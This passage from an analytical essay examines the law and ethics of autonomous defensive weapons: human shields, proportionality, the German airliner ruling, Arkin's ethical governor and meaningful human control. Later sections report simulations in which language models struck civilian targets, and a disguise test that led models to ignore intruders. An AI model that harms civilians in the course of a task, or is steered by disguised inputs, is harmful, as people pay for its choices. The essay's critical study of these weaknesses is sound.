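- The December 2016 revision restored them to the assessment unless they were taking a direct part in hostilities. It also required feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* reported. But it allowed attackers to consider the enemy's responsibility for using voluntary shields when deciding whether harm was excessive.
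- The July 2023 revision added the presumption of civilian status. Krass's account of it does not mention shields.

The 2016 provision on responsibility is still open to dispute. Haque calls it a discount without a sound legal basis, while *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* says the revised manual may provide a legal basis for more aggressive force against those who use shields. The 2023 presumption should narrow the practical difference, because an officer who cannot tell whether someone is a participant now has a clearer duty to assume they are not.

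It can be hard to tell whether people are voluntary human shields. Common Dreams (2026) reported that people formed a human chain outside a power plant in Tabriz in April 2026, after President Trump threatened to destroy Iranian infrastructure. A photograph of the chain can't show whether everyone in it came freely. They were also not necessarily shields in the legal sense, because if the plant was not a military objective, attacking it would have been illegal with or without them.

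#### When the dispute changes the answer

Suppose the fast boat is certainly carrying a bomb, 200 sailors are likely to die if it hits, and five captives are aboard. Every view described here would probably allow the shot if no less harmful means could stop the boat. The weight given to shields matters more in closer cases. Suppose instead that the boat carries ten people and a machine gun, and threatens only an unmanned patrol craft. If the ten are civilians who count fully, killing them to save a machine looks excessive. Under Dinstein's relaxed test the answer is less clear, and if all ten are volunteers whom Schmitt would treat as participants, proportionality does not rule out the shot.

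A newer debate could restrict the attacker further. Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of "Incidental" Civilian Harm* (2025) discusses the thesis that civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is a mere side effect of the attack. On that reading, a shot expected to kill thirty captives and one helmsman might not qualify for a proportionality assessment at all.

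### Protecting one's own forces

When a defender fires, the military advantage is usually the survival of its own people and equipment. Most members of Gill and colleagues' group agreed that this can count as a military advantage, at least in some circumstances. Their example is an attack on the source of enemy fire to save troops being fired on. Stopping a boat full of explosives seconds before it reaches a ship is very similar. The advantage must still be concrete and direct, so a vague belief that small boats are dangerous isn't enough.

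The group added two limits. Soldiers' lives do not automatically outweigh those of civilians, and an attacker who picks a safer but more destructive method cannot count the extra safety as a military advantage. The standard example is bombing from high altitude, which protects the pilot but may harm more civilians. The group considered this advantage hypothetical because it depends on a comparison with a lower flight that never took place. It also worried that attackers could manipulate the test by comparing their plan with an especially dangerous alternative.

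On the warship, the officer might have to choose between hitting the whole boat at 700 meters and aiming carefully at its engine at 450. The early shot is safer for the ship but worse for the captives. Saving the ship counts in favor of either shot, but the extra safety margin from shooting early would not count as a further advantage of the early one. That margin can still affect which precautions are feasible, since the group accepted force protection as a relevant consideration in judging feasibility. If waiting until 450 meters leaves no time for a second attempt, the officer may reasonably conclude that waiting isn't feasible. If the real danger to the ship is small, the officer should wait.

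### The ethics of killing shields

The moral problem predates automated weapons. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described innocent people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tanks, so that nobody could hit the tanks without hitting them. He called them "innocent shields of threats" and asked, without answering, whether they may fire back in self-defense if the defender may fire. If captives on the boat could reach a rifle and stop the warship's gunner, it is hard to see what they would be doing wrong. They have done nothing to forfeit their claim not to be killed, so any justification for killing them must rest on something other than their own conduct.

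The traditional justification is the doctrine of double effect, under which harm that a person intends, as an end or a means, is harder to justify than harm that the person merely foresees. One test is whether the plan would work just as well if the victims weren't there. Firing at the boat would stop it just as well if there were no captives on deck, so their deaths are not the means of stopping it. An officer who fires to teach the enemy that shields don't work comes closer to using the deaths as a means.

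One well-known objection comes from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which describes cave explorers whose only way out is blocked by a man stuck in the opening. They have dynamite, but Foot observed that it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they meant only to blow him up and not to kill him. An officer who shoots through a captive's chest to hit the boat engine behind might seem to be making the same excuse, but the cases differ in one respect. The explorers need to remove the man's body because it is the obstacle, while the officer needs to stop the boat.

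In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. She imagined a pilot asking whether it is permissible to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital, and thought it absurd to reply that this depends on the pilot's intentions. On this view, the answer depends on what will happen to the factory and the children. Thomson also argued that people may not kill an innocent bystander to save their own lives, even as a side effect of escaping. Applied strictly, this would forbid the officer from killing one captive to save one sailor, though it doesn't settle what to do when 200 lives are at stake.

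Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) keeps double effect but adds that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them, and must accept some risk to themselves in doing so. Walzer's example comes from Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War, who had to throw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted down first in case civilians were there, which gave any Germans below a chance to shoot. A warning burst at the fast boat also adds risk, because it uses seconds that the ship's crew may need. Walzer's principle supports accepting some of that risk, but not waiting until the ship is almost certain to sink.

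Whoever tied the captives to the boat is responsible for their deaths, but the officer may be responsible as well. Haque argues in Just Security that one party's responsibility in war does not reduce another's. Suppose a bank robber holds a cashier in front of him and the police shoot through her to save the money. The robber may well be guilty of her death, but the police have still done something terrible. His guilt helps determine who should go to prison, not whether the police were justified in killing her to save the money.

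Harm from falling debris is morally different, because the interceptor diverts or breaks up a danger that already exists. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* compares such diversion with the trolley problem, in which someone can steer a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. Many people accept steering the trolley even though they would refuse to kill a bystander as a means of saving others. This intuition supports intercepting a rocket over a city more than it supports firing on the boat, where the defender's own bullets kill the captives.

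### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a law on a closely related problem. The German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a January 2003 incident in which a man circled over Frankfurt in a stolen motor glider and threatened to crash it. From 2005, section 14(3) of the Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it against human lives and force was the only way to avert the danger. Several lawyers and a pilot, all of whom flew often, brought a complaint, arguing that the law allowed the state to kill them as passengers.

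On February 15, 2006, the court declared the provision void for two reasons. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose at home, and the provision violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew are already helpless in the hijackers' hands, and that by killing them to save people on the ground, the state would also treat them as mere objects and deny them their value as human beings.

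The court rejected several arguments against this conclusion. It held that human life has the same constitutional protection however long it is likely to last, so the state could not justify killing the passengers on the grounds that they would die within minutes anyway. The court called it an unrealistic fiction that people who board an aircraft consent to the military shooting it down. It also rejected the suggestion that passengers become part of the weapon, because that would describe people as things. The state has a duty to protect those on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

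The court also considered that people on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening in a cockpit, and that the situation may change in moments. Because an aircraft crosses German airspace quickly, officials would have to decide early, on incomplete information, and might kill passengers whose crew was about to regain control. This reasoning also applies quite well to the boat, even for people who reject the court's view of dignity, because the claim that the captives will die anyway depends on how strong the evidence is that the boat will explode.

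The ruling is a limited guide to war because the court was reviewing a peacetime law and did not address attacks aimed at destroying the state and its legal order. It found no dignity violation in shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one with only attackers aboard, although the problem of legislative competence remained. It did not decide whether a pilot who shot down an airliner anyway would be criminally liable. In 2012 the full court relaxed the limits on using military weapons inside the country for disasters of exceptional scale, but it did not withdraw the reasoning about innocent passengers.

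If the dignity argument applied fully in war, it would cast doubt on most attacks expected to kill civilians, which the proportionality rule allows within limits. Treating war differently can be defended on the grounds that it involves a rival armed force rather than a single crime, but that defense may seem weak to a captive on deck. The ruling is a better guide for a ship in a peacetime harbor, where human rights law sets a stricter standard for lethal force than the law of war does.

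### What the officer would have to know

The officer needs mostly the same facts to apply the rules as to apply the moral arguments, and can learn some of them long before the boat appears but may never learn others.

| Fact | Why it matters | When the officer could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the boat is attacking | Decides whether it is a military objective | Speed and heading within seconds; purpose perhaps only when it is too late |
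| How many people are aboard | Sets the scale of the expected harm | Those on deck within seconds; those below deck probably not |
| Whether they are attackers | Attackers do not count as civilian harm | Sometimes, from weapons or bound hands |
| Whether shields came willingly | Decides their weight on some views | Almost never in the time available |
| What the ship could lose | Sets the military advantage | Mostly beforehand, though the size of the charge is a guess |
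| What each kind of shot would do | Affects both expected harm and precautions | Partly beforehand, through tests and practice |
| Whether a gentler option remains | Decides whether the shot is necessary | Quickly, if the crew has rehearsed the options |

Purpose and willingness are the hardest to establish because they concern what people are thinking. Janina Dill, whom Haque cites, notes that attackers often can't know whether civilians are near a target voluntarily and to shield it. Haque infers that if a discount for volunteers requires decisive evidence, attackers will in practice have to give every civilian full weight. That is a good reason to adopt full weight as the rule for fast decisions, even if Schmitt is right in principle. The officer then has one fewer thing to find out, and no one can lose protection because the officer misjudged their motives.

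There is no similar shortcut for deciding whether the boat is attacking. Presuming it is innocent reduces the risk of killing a frightened family but increases the risk of losing the ship, and the treaty does not specify how likely an attack must be to justify firing. Computing proportionality would require both the probability of an attack and the number of people aboard.

If the gun is in veto or fully automatic mode, the crew has to guess at these facts when it chooses the settings. A crew that sets the gun to fire at small craft inside 500 meters is assuming that almost any boat that comes so close, so fast, is hostile. That may be reasonable while the port is closed, but if the port reopens or people begin fleeing the city by sea, the same setting may become unlawful.

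## Can a machine weigh civilian harm against protecting the mission?

A gun that fires at any small craft inside 500 meters doesn't weigh civilian harm against the mission, because the crew did that when they chose the setting. Engineers and lawyers have proposed systems that would estimate how many civilians a shot is likely to kill and compare that with what the shot would achieve. Software can already do parts of this, such as predicting a weapon's effects on its surroundings and checking them against a limit a commander has chosen. But physics doesn't determine what that limit should be. For the fast boat, the software would also lack some of the facts it needs, including who is on deck and why.

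In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality* (2023), Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, divides the proportionality judgment into estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do these jobs, and commanders often rely on analysts or software for the harm estimate.

Estimating civilian harm is mostly measurement. Test firings can show what a 20 mm round does after it goes through a hull, and the number of people behind the hull is a fact, even if nobody on the warship knows it. Deciding which harms to include requires a value judgment. Zając describes an attack on a bridge that also damages a power plant, and people later die because they can't phone for an ambulance. Zając would count those deaths but expects some lawyers to disagree. On the boat, a captive who survives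 the gunfire but drowns with bound hands should plainly count, yet a program that models only bullets and fragments would miss that death.

Military advantage is harder to measure. Commanders can count destroyed tanks and measure captured ground, but their value depends on the plan. Zając points out that one tank can matter a lot if it blocks the main route of a coming offensive, and much less if the commander has chosen another route. The value of stopping the boat likewise depends on the warship's mission. If the warship is the only one that can clear mines ahead of a relief convoy, losing it would do harm beyond the deaths of its crew, and sensors can't measure that additional harm.

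Whether the harm is excessive is almost entirely a value judgment. Zając asks whether maiming five people is better than killing one, and whether saving Notre Dame is worth a life, and suggests that giving an exact answer would be a sign of insanity. On weighing lives against lives, Zając quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians "at roughly one to one". By that standard, the officer could accept about as many dead captives as sailors saved. Software would run equally well whether a programmer gave it Hurka's ratio or a ratio of five to one.

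### Collateral damage estimates and casualty thresholds

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm using a procedure called the "collateral damage estimate methodology", which Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe in *Out of the Loop*. To estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to harm, planners consider the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, how likely civilians are to be in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. Because the procedure uses objective data and scientific algorithms, Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an autonomous weapon could run something like it. Zając notes that even authors skeptical of such weapons accept that they could do the basic calculation. The procedure should work better for a building whose occupants analysts have studied for days than for a boat that turned toward a ship half a minute ago.

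According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the estimate determines how senior the person who approves an attack must be, and that person must still weigh the harm against the advantage to decide whether the attack is lawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes the US "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. If it exceeds a set threshold, the secretary of defense or the president must approve the strike. Drawing on research by Gregory McNeal, Drinkall gives a threshold of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A strike could be unlawful below that threshold or lawful above it, depending on how important the target was.

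Such a threshold would work differently in an automated gun. When a planned strike exceeds it, someone more senior has to review the strike. With 24 seconds left, there is no time for that review, so the threshold would become the rule for when to fire. A commander who chose 30 deaths as the trigger for a review may never have meant that 29 were acceptable.

### Arkin's ethical governor

One well-known design for a weapon that does some of the weighing itself is the "ethical governor". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype with colleagues in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe bounds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works in this order:

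1. **Evidence.** It turns data from sensors and outside intelligence into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The identification of the target must reach a level of certainty that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** It checks these statements against constraints, which are logical rules taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. One rule forbids attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark. If the attack would break any prohibition, the governor blocks it.
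3. **Obligation.** It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, the weapon doesn't fire, because the designers did not consider mere permission to be enough.
4. **Harm estimate and choice of weapon.** It starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release points, estimating casualties and damage for each. It keeps the least harmful one that breaks no prohibition. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it holds fire.
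5. **Human override.** An operator can reverse the result in either direction.

The governor compares harm with advantage by looking up the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5, in a small table. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and 5 allows high damage. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical. The governor therefore applies a value judgment that people made when they filled in the table and rated the target.

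*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a system in which overriding the governor to fire is much harder than overriding it to hold fire. Firing against its ruling requires coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must also read and check off each rule that the shot would break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to omit this option. A single operator can stop the weapon from firing at once, without reading anything. The officer watching the fast boat could therefore prevent a wrong shot. But if the governor mistook an attacker for a fisherman, the officer would probably not complete the steps needed to fire before the boat arrived.

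Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

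These results show that software can apply such rules once it has the facts. Here the simulation supplied them, including which people were enemies and which building was a hospital. The designers said that accurate target identification by a real system in the fog of war was a major assumption, and they had not yet decided how the system would update an identification as new intelligence arrived. They had also built only part of the "responsibility advisor", which shows operators the rules before a mission and records that they accept responsibility. To test it, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and checked whether the right warnings appeared. Arkin and colleagues described the work as "proof of concept only", and Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that only the Defense Department could say whether it would use the design.

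The governor also requires a fixed level of certainty before firing becomes an option, whatever is at stake, which is a poor rule for the boat case. With a threshold of 80 percent, it would hold fire on a boat that was 79 percent likely to be a bomb, whether the ship had 2 sailors aboard or 200.

### Expected deaths on the fast boat

A calculation of expected deaths does take the stakes into account. Suppose the boat has a 0.7 probability of being an attacker, an attack succeeds half the time if the ship holds fire, and a successful attack kills 10 of the crew. Holding fire then leads to 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5 expected deaths. Suppose also that there is a 0.5 probability that four captives are aboard the boat, and that firing would certainly stop it and kill any captives. Firing then leads to 0.5 × 4 = 2 expected deaths, not counting the attackers, so firing looks better.

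If the probability of an attack is only 0.3, holding fire leads to 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 expected deaths, which is now fewer than firing would cause. The two options are equal at a probability of 0.4. A system that reported 0.45 when the right figure was 0.35 would fire when it should have held.

The result also depends on what the programmer puts into the calculation. The example leaves out the captives who would die if the ship held fire and the bomb went off. It also assumes captives are equally likely whether or not the boat is attacking, though an innocent crew has no reason to carry captives. If the boat is innocent, all five people aboard are civilians, and firing kills them all. The table shows the result when the programmer corrects one of these points at a time.

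| Version of the calculation | Attack probability 0.7 | Attack probability 0.3 | Options equal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first stated | Hold 3.5, fire 2.0 | Hold 1.5, fire 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Captives also die if the attack succeeds | Hold 4.2, fire 2.0 | Hold 1.8, fire 2.0 | 0.33 |
| An innocent boat carries five civilians, and only an attacking boat may have captives | Hold 3.5, fire 2.9 | Hold 1.5, fire 4.1 | 0.63 |

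The second row raises a moral question as well as a factual one. Germany's constitutional court refused to treat hijacked passengers' lives as worth less because they seemed about to die anyway, and a programmer would have to decide whether to follow that ruling. The third row corrects a plain mistake and has a larger effect. At an attack probability of 0.5, the correction changes the first version's recommendation from firing to holding fire.

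Comparing only two options can also miss the best one. Suppose that shooting at the engine stops the boat 80 percent of the time and kills one captive on average if captives are aboard. Using the first version's other numbers, the expected deaths are 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2 at an attack probability of 0.7, and 0.8 at 0.3. In both cases, that is fewer than from holding fire or firing at the whole boat. The governor's search through weapons and release points is useful because it considers more than two options, though someone has to include the less harmful ones.

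#### Where would the probabilities come from?

The calculation is reliable only if its probabilities are calibrated. Of the boats that a system gives a 0.7 probability of attacking, about 70 percent should turn out to be attackers. An accurate detector can still be badly calibrated if designers ignore how common attacks are. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of attacking boats and 1 percent of innocent ones. If one approaching boat in 1,000 is an attacker, the detector will flag about 10 innocent boats for every attacker, so a flagged boat has only about a 9 percent chance of being an attacker. If the port is closed and one approaching boat in 10 is an attacker, that chance rises to about 92 percent. The crew would have to update the calculation when the port reopened, just as it would have to update a fixed setting.

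Checking the calibration would take many real encounters. If a perfectly calibrated system assigned a 0.7 probability of attack to each of 20 boats, anything from 10 to 18 attacks would be unremarkable. Twenty encounters therefore could not reliably distinguish this system from one that was off by 0.1, which is enough to reverse the decision in the example. Simulations would provide more data, but their designer chooses how often the simulated boats attack, so the results would not show how often real boats do.

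#### Why this is not the legal test

The law forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't require the officer to choose the option with fewer expected deaths. The advantage may be the survival of a ship, which has no fixed value in lives. An attack may therefore be lawful even if it is expected to kill somewhat more people than it saves. Saving more people than it kills may not make an attack lawful if the crew skipped a feasible warning or had too little reason to think the boat was hostile. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that excessiveness isn't judged by comparing casualty counts.

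Weighing the sailors' lives against civilian harm is itself controversial. Most of Gill and colleagues' group would allow it in some circumstances, but Schmitt and Thurnher treat the protection of one's own forces as a question of which precautions are feasible. On their view, firing would need some other advantage, such as destroying an enemy weapon, and the 3.5 expected deaths would not count directly in the comparison.

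In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), the legal scholar Winter argued for bringing the two tests closer together. Winter considers proportionality fundamentally utilitarian and wants states to build algorithms from Jeremy Bentham's methods for comparing pleasure and pain. States could then hold machines to a tougher standard than the law now requires. The proposal is coherent as a policy, and writing down the weights would at least let people argue about them. But Winter summarizes proportionality as requiring the gain to outweigh the harm, which is stricter than the treaty's wording. An algorithm built that way would apply a new rule, and someone would still have to choose its weights.

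### Making the judgment beforehand

Zając doubts that software without human-level understanding can judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, and so asks when people can make that judgment in advance. The simplest approach is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or to forbid any shot that would cause them more than negligible harm. Zając expects this to leave most naval targets and almost all aerial ones available. That is too optimistic for a warship off a port or an air-defense battery near an airline route. If the ship's gun were forbidden to cause more than negligible civilian harm, it would never fire on a boat with a suspected captive aboard, so an attacker could disable the defense with a single captive.

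The strict rule makes more sense for expendable machines. Arkin and colleagues note that a robot has no need to invoke self-defense and can put civilian lives above its own survival. Zając similarly argues that a machine can shoot second, or sacrifice itself, where soldiers could not. An unmanned patrol boat could therefore risk being blown up to approach the fast boat for a closer look. The warship's own gun can't be allowed to run the same risk, because that would endanger the crew.

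Zając's next approach is for commanders to judge particular targets in advance. A commander studies a target, decides how much civilian harm would be excessive, and sends a weapon that estimates the harm on arrival and turns back if it exceeds the limit. Pilots already carry out strikes on similar terms. Zając adds that the judgment needs an expiry date. A rail link will probably be as important tomorrow as today, but a building may stop being key to the enemy's defense within an hour. This approach could suit return fire at a known launch site if someone had checked the site recently. It would help little with the fast boat, because nobody had picked it out as a target before it turned.

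For targets that nobody has picked out individually, Zając proposes "price tags". Every few days, commanders would decide how much civilian harm destroying a tank, for example, could justify in one sector of the front. Schmitt and Thurnher described a similar threshold ten years earlier and thought one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander who thought the threshold too high at some point in the war would not use the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected later systems to adjust the number themselves, for example by raising it for a group of tanks or for a tank heading toward the front. Zając would leave such tactical advantages out, which would tend to undervalue targets and make the weapon fire less often.

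Price tags work best when the target's value stays fairly constant. An enemy tank is nearly always worth destroying, although Zając concedes that a weapon may fail to recognize an abandoned one and kill civilians for almost no military gain. A speedboat is worth destroying only if it is attacking, so a price tag of three captives for "an attacking boat" assumes the officer has already settled the hardest question, whether the boat is attacking. The tag could be useful once the crew had established that the boat was hostile, but before then it could make a guess about the boat's intent look like a policy.

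### Is there a common scale?

Several lawyers object on principle to assigning military targets a value in civilian lives. Zając quotes Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that one cannot say "a factory is worth x civilians", and Daniele Amoroso's warning that such values would trivialize proportionality by making it purely quantitative. Human Rights Watch has argued that programmers could not reproduce the psychological processes behind a human judgment of proportionality.

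Zając replies that if nobody could weigh a target against civilian lives, nobody could apply the proportionality rule. Most people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive, and that killing one usually isn't. Hospitals and health services follow rules that experts drafted in advance for triage or distributing vaccines, and few people call that inhuman. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the law requires commanders to be reasonable rather than precise, so a threshold doesn't have to be exact.

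These replies refute the claim that no threshold could be defensible, because a cautious limit can stay within the range where nearly everyone agrees. They help less with disputed cases, where the law leaves room for judgment but a program still needs a fixed limit. Replacing numbers with categories doesn't solve this. Zając discusses J. D. Wright's proposal to rate both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and observes that people would then argue about what "moderate" means.

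Markus Wagner raises a different objection, that no one can know in advance the military value of destroying a radar station at a particular moment. Zając answers that some delay must be acceptable, because otherwise nobody could fire artillery or torpedoes, which take time to reach their targets. This is a good answer for delays of minutes or hours, but it is weaker when the weapon relies on a setting its crew chose a week earlier.

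### Can newer AI do the weighing?

In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage. Language models can now discuss the proportionality rule fluently, but tests of that knowledge show little about how well they would weigh civilian harm against military advantage. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military uses of language models, includes a question about a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can give this answer without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

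Drinkall tested models' choices rather than their knowledge by having GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 act for nations in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Across the models, the average expected civilian toll of their actions rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Newer models may behave quite differently, but that would not change Drinkall's broader point that choosing a model also means choosing how much civilian harm to tolerate, even if buyers don't see it that way.

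*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an operator and an AI agent making a proportionality assessment together. They have an hour to weigh suppressing an air-defense network without firing on it against the loss of civilian fiber-optic service. The model's figure for military advantage depends partly on how much authority the operator delegates, and at one point it falls below zero. A target's value presumably should not depend on who assesses it, so the simulation is better evidence about how such teams might share work than about how to measure military advantage.

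#### Unfamiliar scenes

A system has to recognize civilians before it can weigh harm to them, and much of the technical work is still on a simpler problem. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated publicly available detection models on military scenes that included small and partly hidden objects. It used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and counted both buses and tanks as vehicles. This made it easier to evaluate models trained on civilian images, but even a perfect score would not show that a model could tell a bus from a tank, let alone a captive from a guard.

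*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) came closer to testing a real choice between hostile and harmless contacts. In its simulation, language models directed four drones defending an area against four intruders, while a bird and two civilian drones also flew inward. The models received each contact's position and velocity and a reference picture of it. A defender that collided with any contact was lost. Over five runs, teams using GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders to birds or civilian drones, while each team using the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 3 to 5 of its 20 defenders that way.

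So a good model can sometimes spare harmless contacts without special training. But the task was much easier than judging the boat. The pictures were not camera views from a moving ship, no contact had people aboard, and there were only five runs. The simulation also paused while the models worked. The median call took 2.0 seconds with the cheaper model and 5.7 seconds with the better one, GPT-6.1 Sol. The better model could answer about four times in the officer's 24 seconds, but usually not once if the boat came out from behind a freighter with 5 seconds left.

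Schmitt and Thurnher object to demanding more of machines than of people, who also face confusing events in combat and have to decide quickly. Arkin expects future robots to become better than soldiers at telling whether a target is legitimate. Holding people and machines to the same standard is reasonable, but it requires testing them on the same scenes, and none of these experiments did that. Mistakes also become more serious when the software is copied across a fleet, because every ship may misread the same unusual boat.

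#### Coercion

None of the experiments described here tested whether a machine can recognize coercion. Training data would be scarce, and the people labeling it would often have to guess, because motives aren't visible in a picture.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) explains why a correct answer may not be enough. In one example, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building, and civilians happen to be there. The crew's belief is true, and they have reason to trust the feed because it has been reliable, but they would have believed the same thing if no civilians had been there. Devitt applies a test from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Software that reports captives whenever it detects hands behind backs fails this test, because it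 would make the same report if the hands were not tied.

If every civilian were given full weight, the software would not need to distinguish captives used as shields from volunteers. It would still need to distinguish both groups from attackers, because the expected-deaths calculation requires the probability that each person is an attacker.

#### An enemy who learns the rule

An enemy can exploit a fixed rule. If the gun holds fire when it detects four or more captives, an attacker can bring four captives, or four accomplices posing as captives. Raising the limit makes the tactic harder but also allows the gun to kill more captives. Commanders could keep the limit secret and change it often, as Zając's regular updates would allow, but an enemy could still learn something about it by watching which boats get through.

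Ullah and colleagues tested a disguise by replacing the intruders' pictures with images of real drones built from preserved birds. The pictures contained obvious clues, including a person holding the drone in two of them. As the central commander of a team, GPT-6.1 Sol left intruders unpursued in 61 percent of its decisions about them, up from 16 percent. When separate copies of the model each directed one drone, they dropped intruders in 59 percent of their answers, up from 1 percent. The models also received information that many intruders were flying faster than any bird in the simulation could, but they still ignored some of these intruders.

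The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. The rates for GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 25 percent and 0 percent. The cheaper model improved much less, and as commander it still ignored disguised intruders in 42 percent of its decisions. The warning worked for the better model because the researchers already knew the trick and could describe it, but a ship's crew may not find out about a new trick until a boat has used it.

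## What counts as meaningful human control, and what do governments require?

Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons, did most to spread the phrase "meaningful human control". It is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons. From 2013 it circulated papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, credit the group with moving the idea to the center of the debate, but also cite an earlier use in writing on robotic warfare from about 2001. They think the phrase appealed to governments partly because anyone can understand it, and partly because its "constructive ambiguity" let states with different views discuss the same demand.

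The phrase "individual attacks" is ambiguous, which makes it less useful to a crew configuring a gun. If the warship's crew switches its gun on for six hours, the attack could mean each burst, each boat or the whole six hours. On the narrowest reading, someone must judge every burst, while on the widest, the person who turned the gun on counts as having already controlled everything it does.

### Four accounts of control

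*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system, which includes the operators and the organization around the machine, to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

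One can test tracking by changing a fact and asking whether the outcome would change. Suppose the five figures on the fast boat were children in life jackets. If the gun responds only to speed and distance and nobody is watching the camera, it would still fire, so the system doesn't track the strongest reason not to fire. An officer at the camera with a working veto could fix this, because the officer is part of the system. Trophy, the vehicle protection system, tracks an approaching rocket very well, but people on the pavement affect the outcome only if the crew notices them beforehand and switches it off.

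An officer who approves every shot can still fail the tracing condition. If nobody has told the officer that the software often mistakes fishing boats for attackers, the officer doesn't understand the system well enough to control it. The account's weakness is that tracking is a matter of degree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how many relevant facts a system may miss before control stops being meaningful. No gun in service, for example, can respond to the fact that someone is a captive. Their conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in a particular arrangement than for drafting a rule.

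Amoroso and Tamburrini do try to draft rules. They want people to prevent unlawful harm when the machine goes wrong, to remain accountable, and to make the decisions that affect other people's lives and property. They doubt that one standard can achieve this for every weapon, so they use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
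2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and engages the target, and a supervisor can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after planning or activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make level 1 or 2 the default. States could agree on exceptions that set a minimum level for a particular use. Level 3 (approval mode) might be enough for targets that people have identified in advance, or where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. Level 4 (veto mode) might be enough for defending sites or vehicles with people in them, and Amoroso and Tamburrini give Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German air-defense gun, as examples. A weapon that loiters, swarms or uses machine learning to make decisions would need more control because it is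 harder to predict. They would rule out level 5.

This seems the most practical of the four accounts, but it has two gaps when applied to fast defense. One is that its exception for defensive systems depends on what the weapon protects, so a warship with people aboard qualifies whatever it is shooting at. Read literally, the exception permits veto mode against the boat with five people on deck as well as against a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry a good deal about weapons operating among civilians, so they would probably not want that result. States could avoid it by adding a condition about the target, for example that it must be an uncrewed munition.

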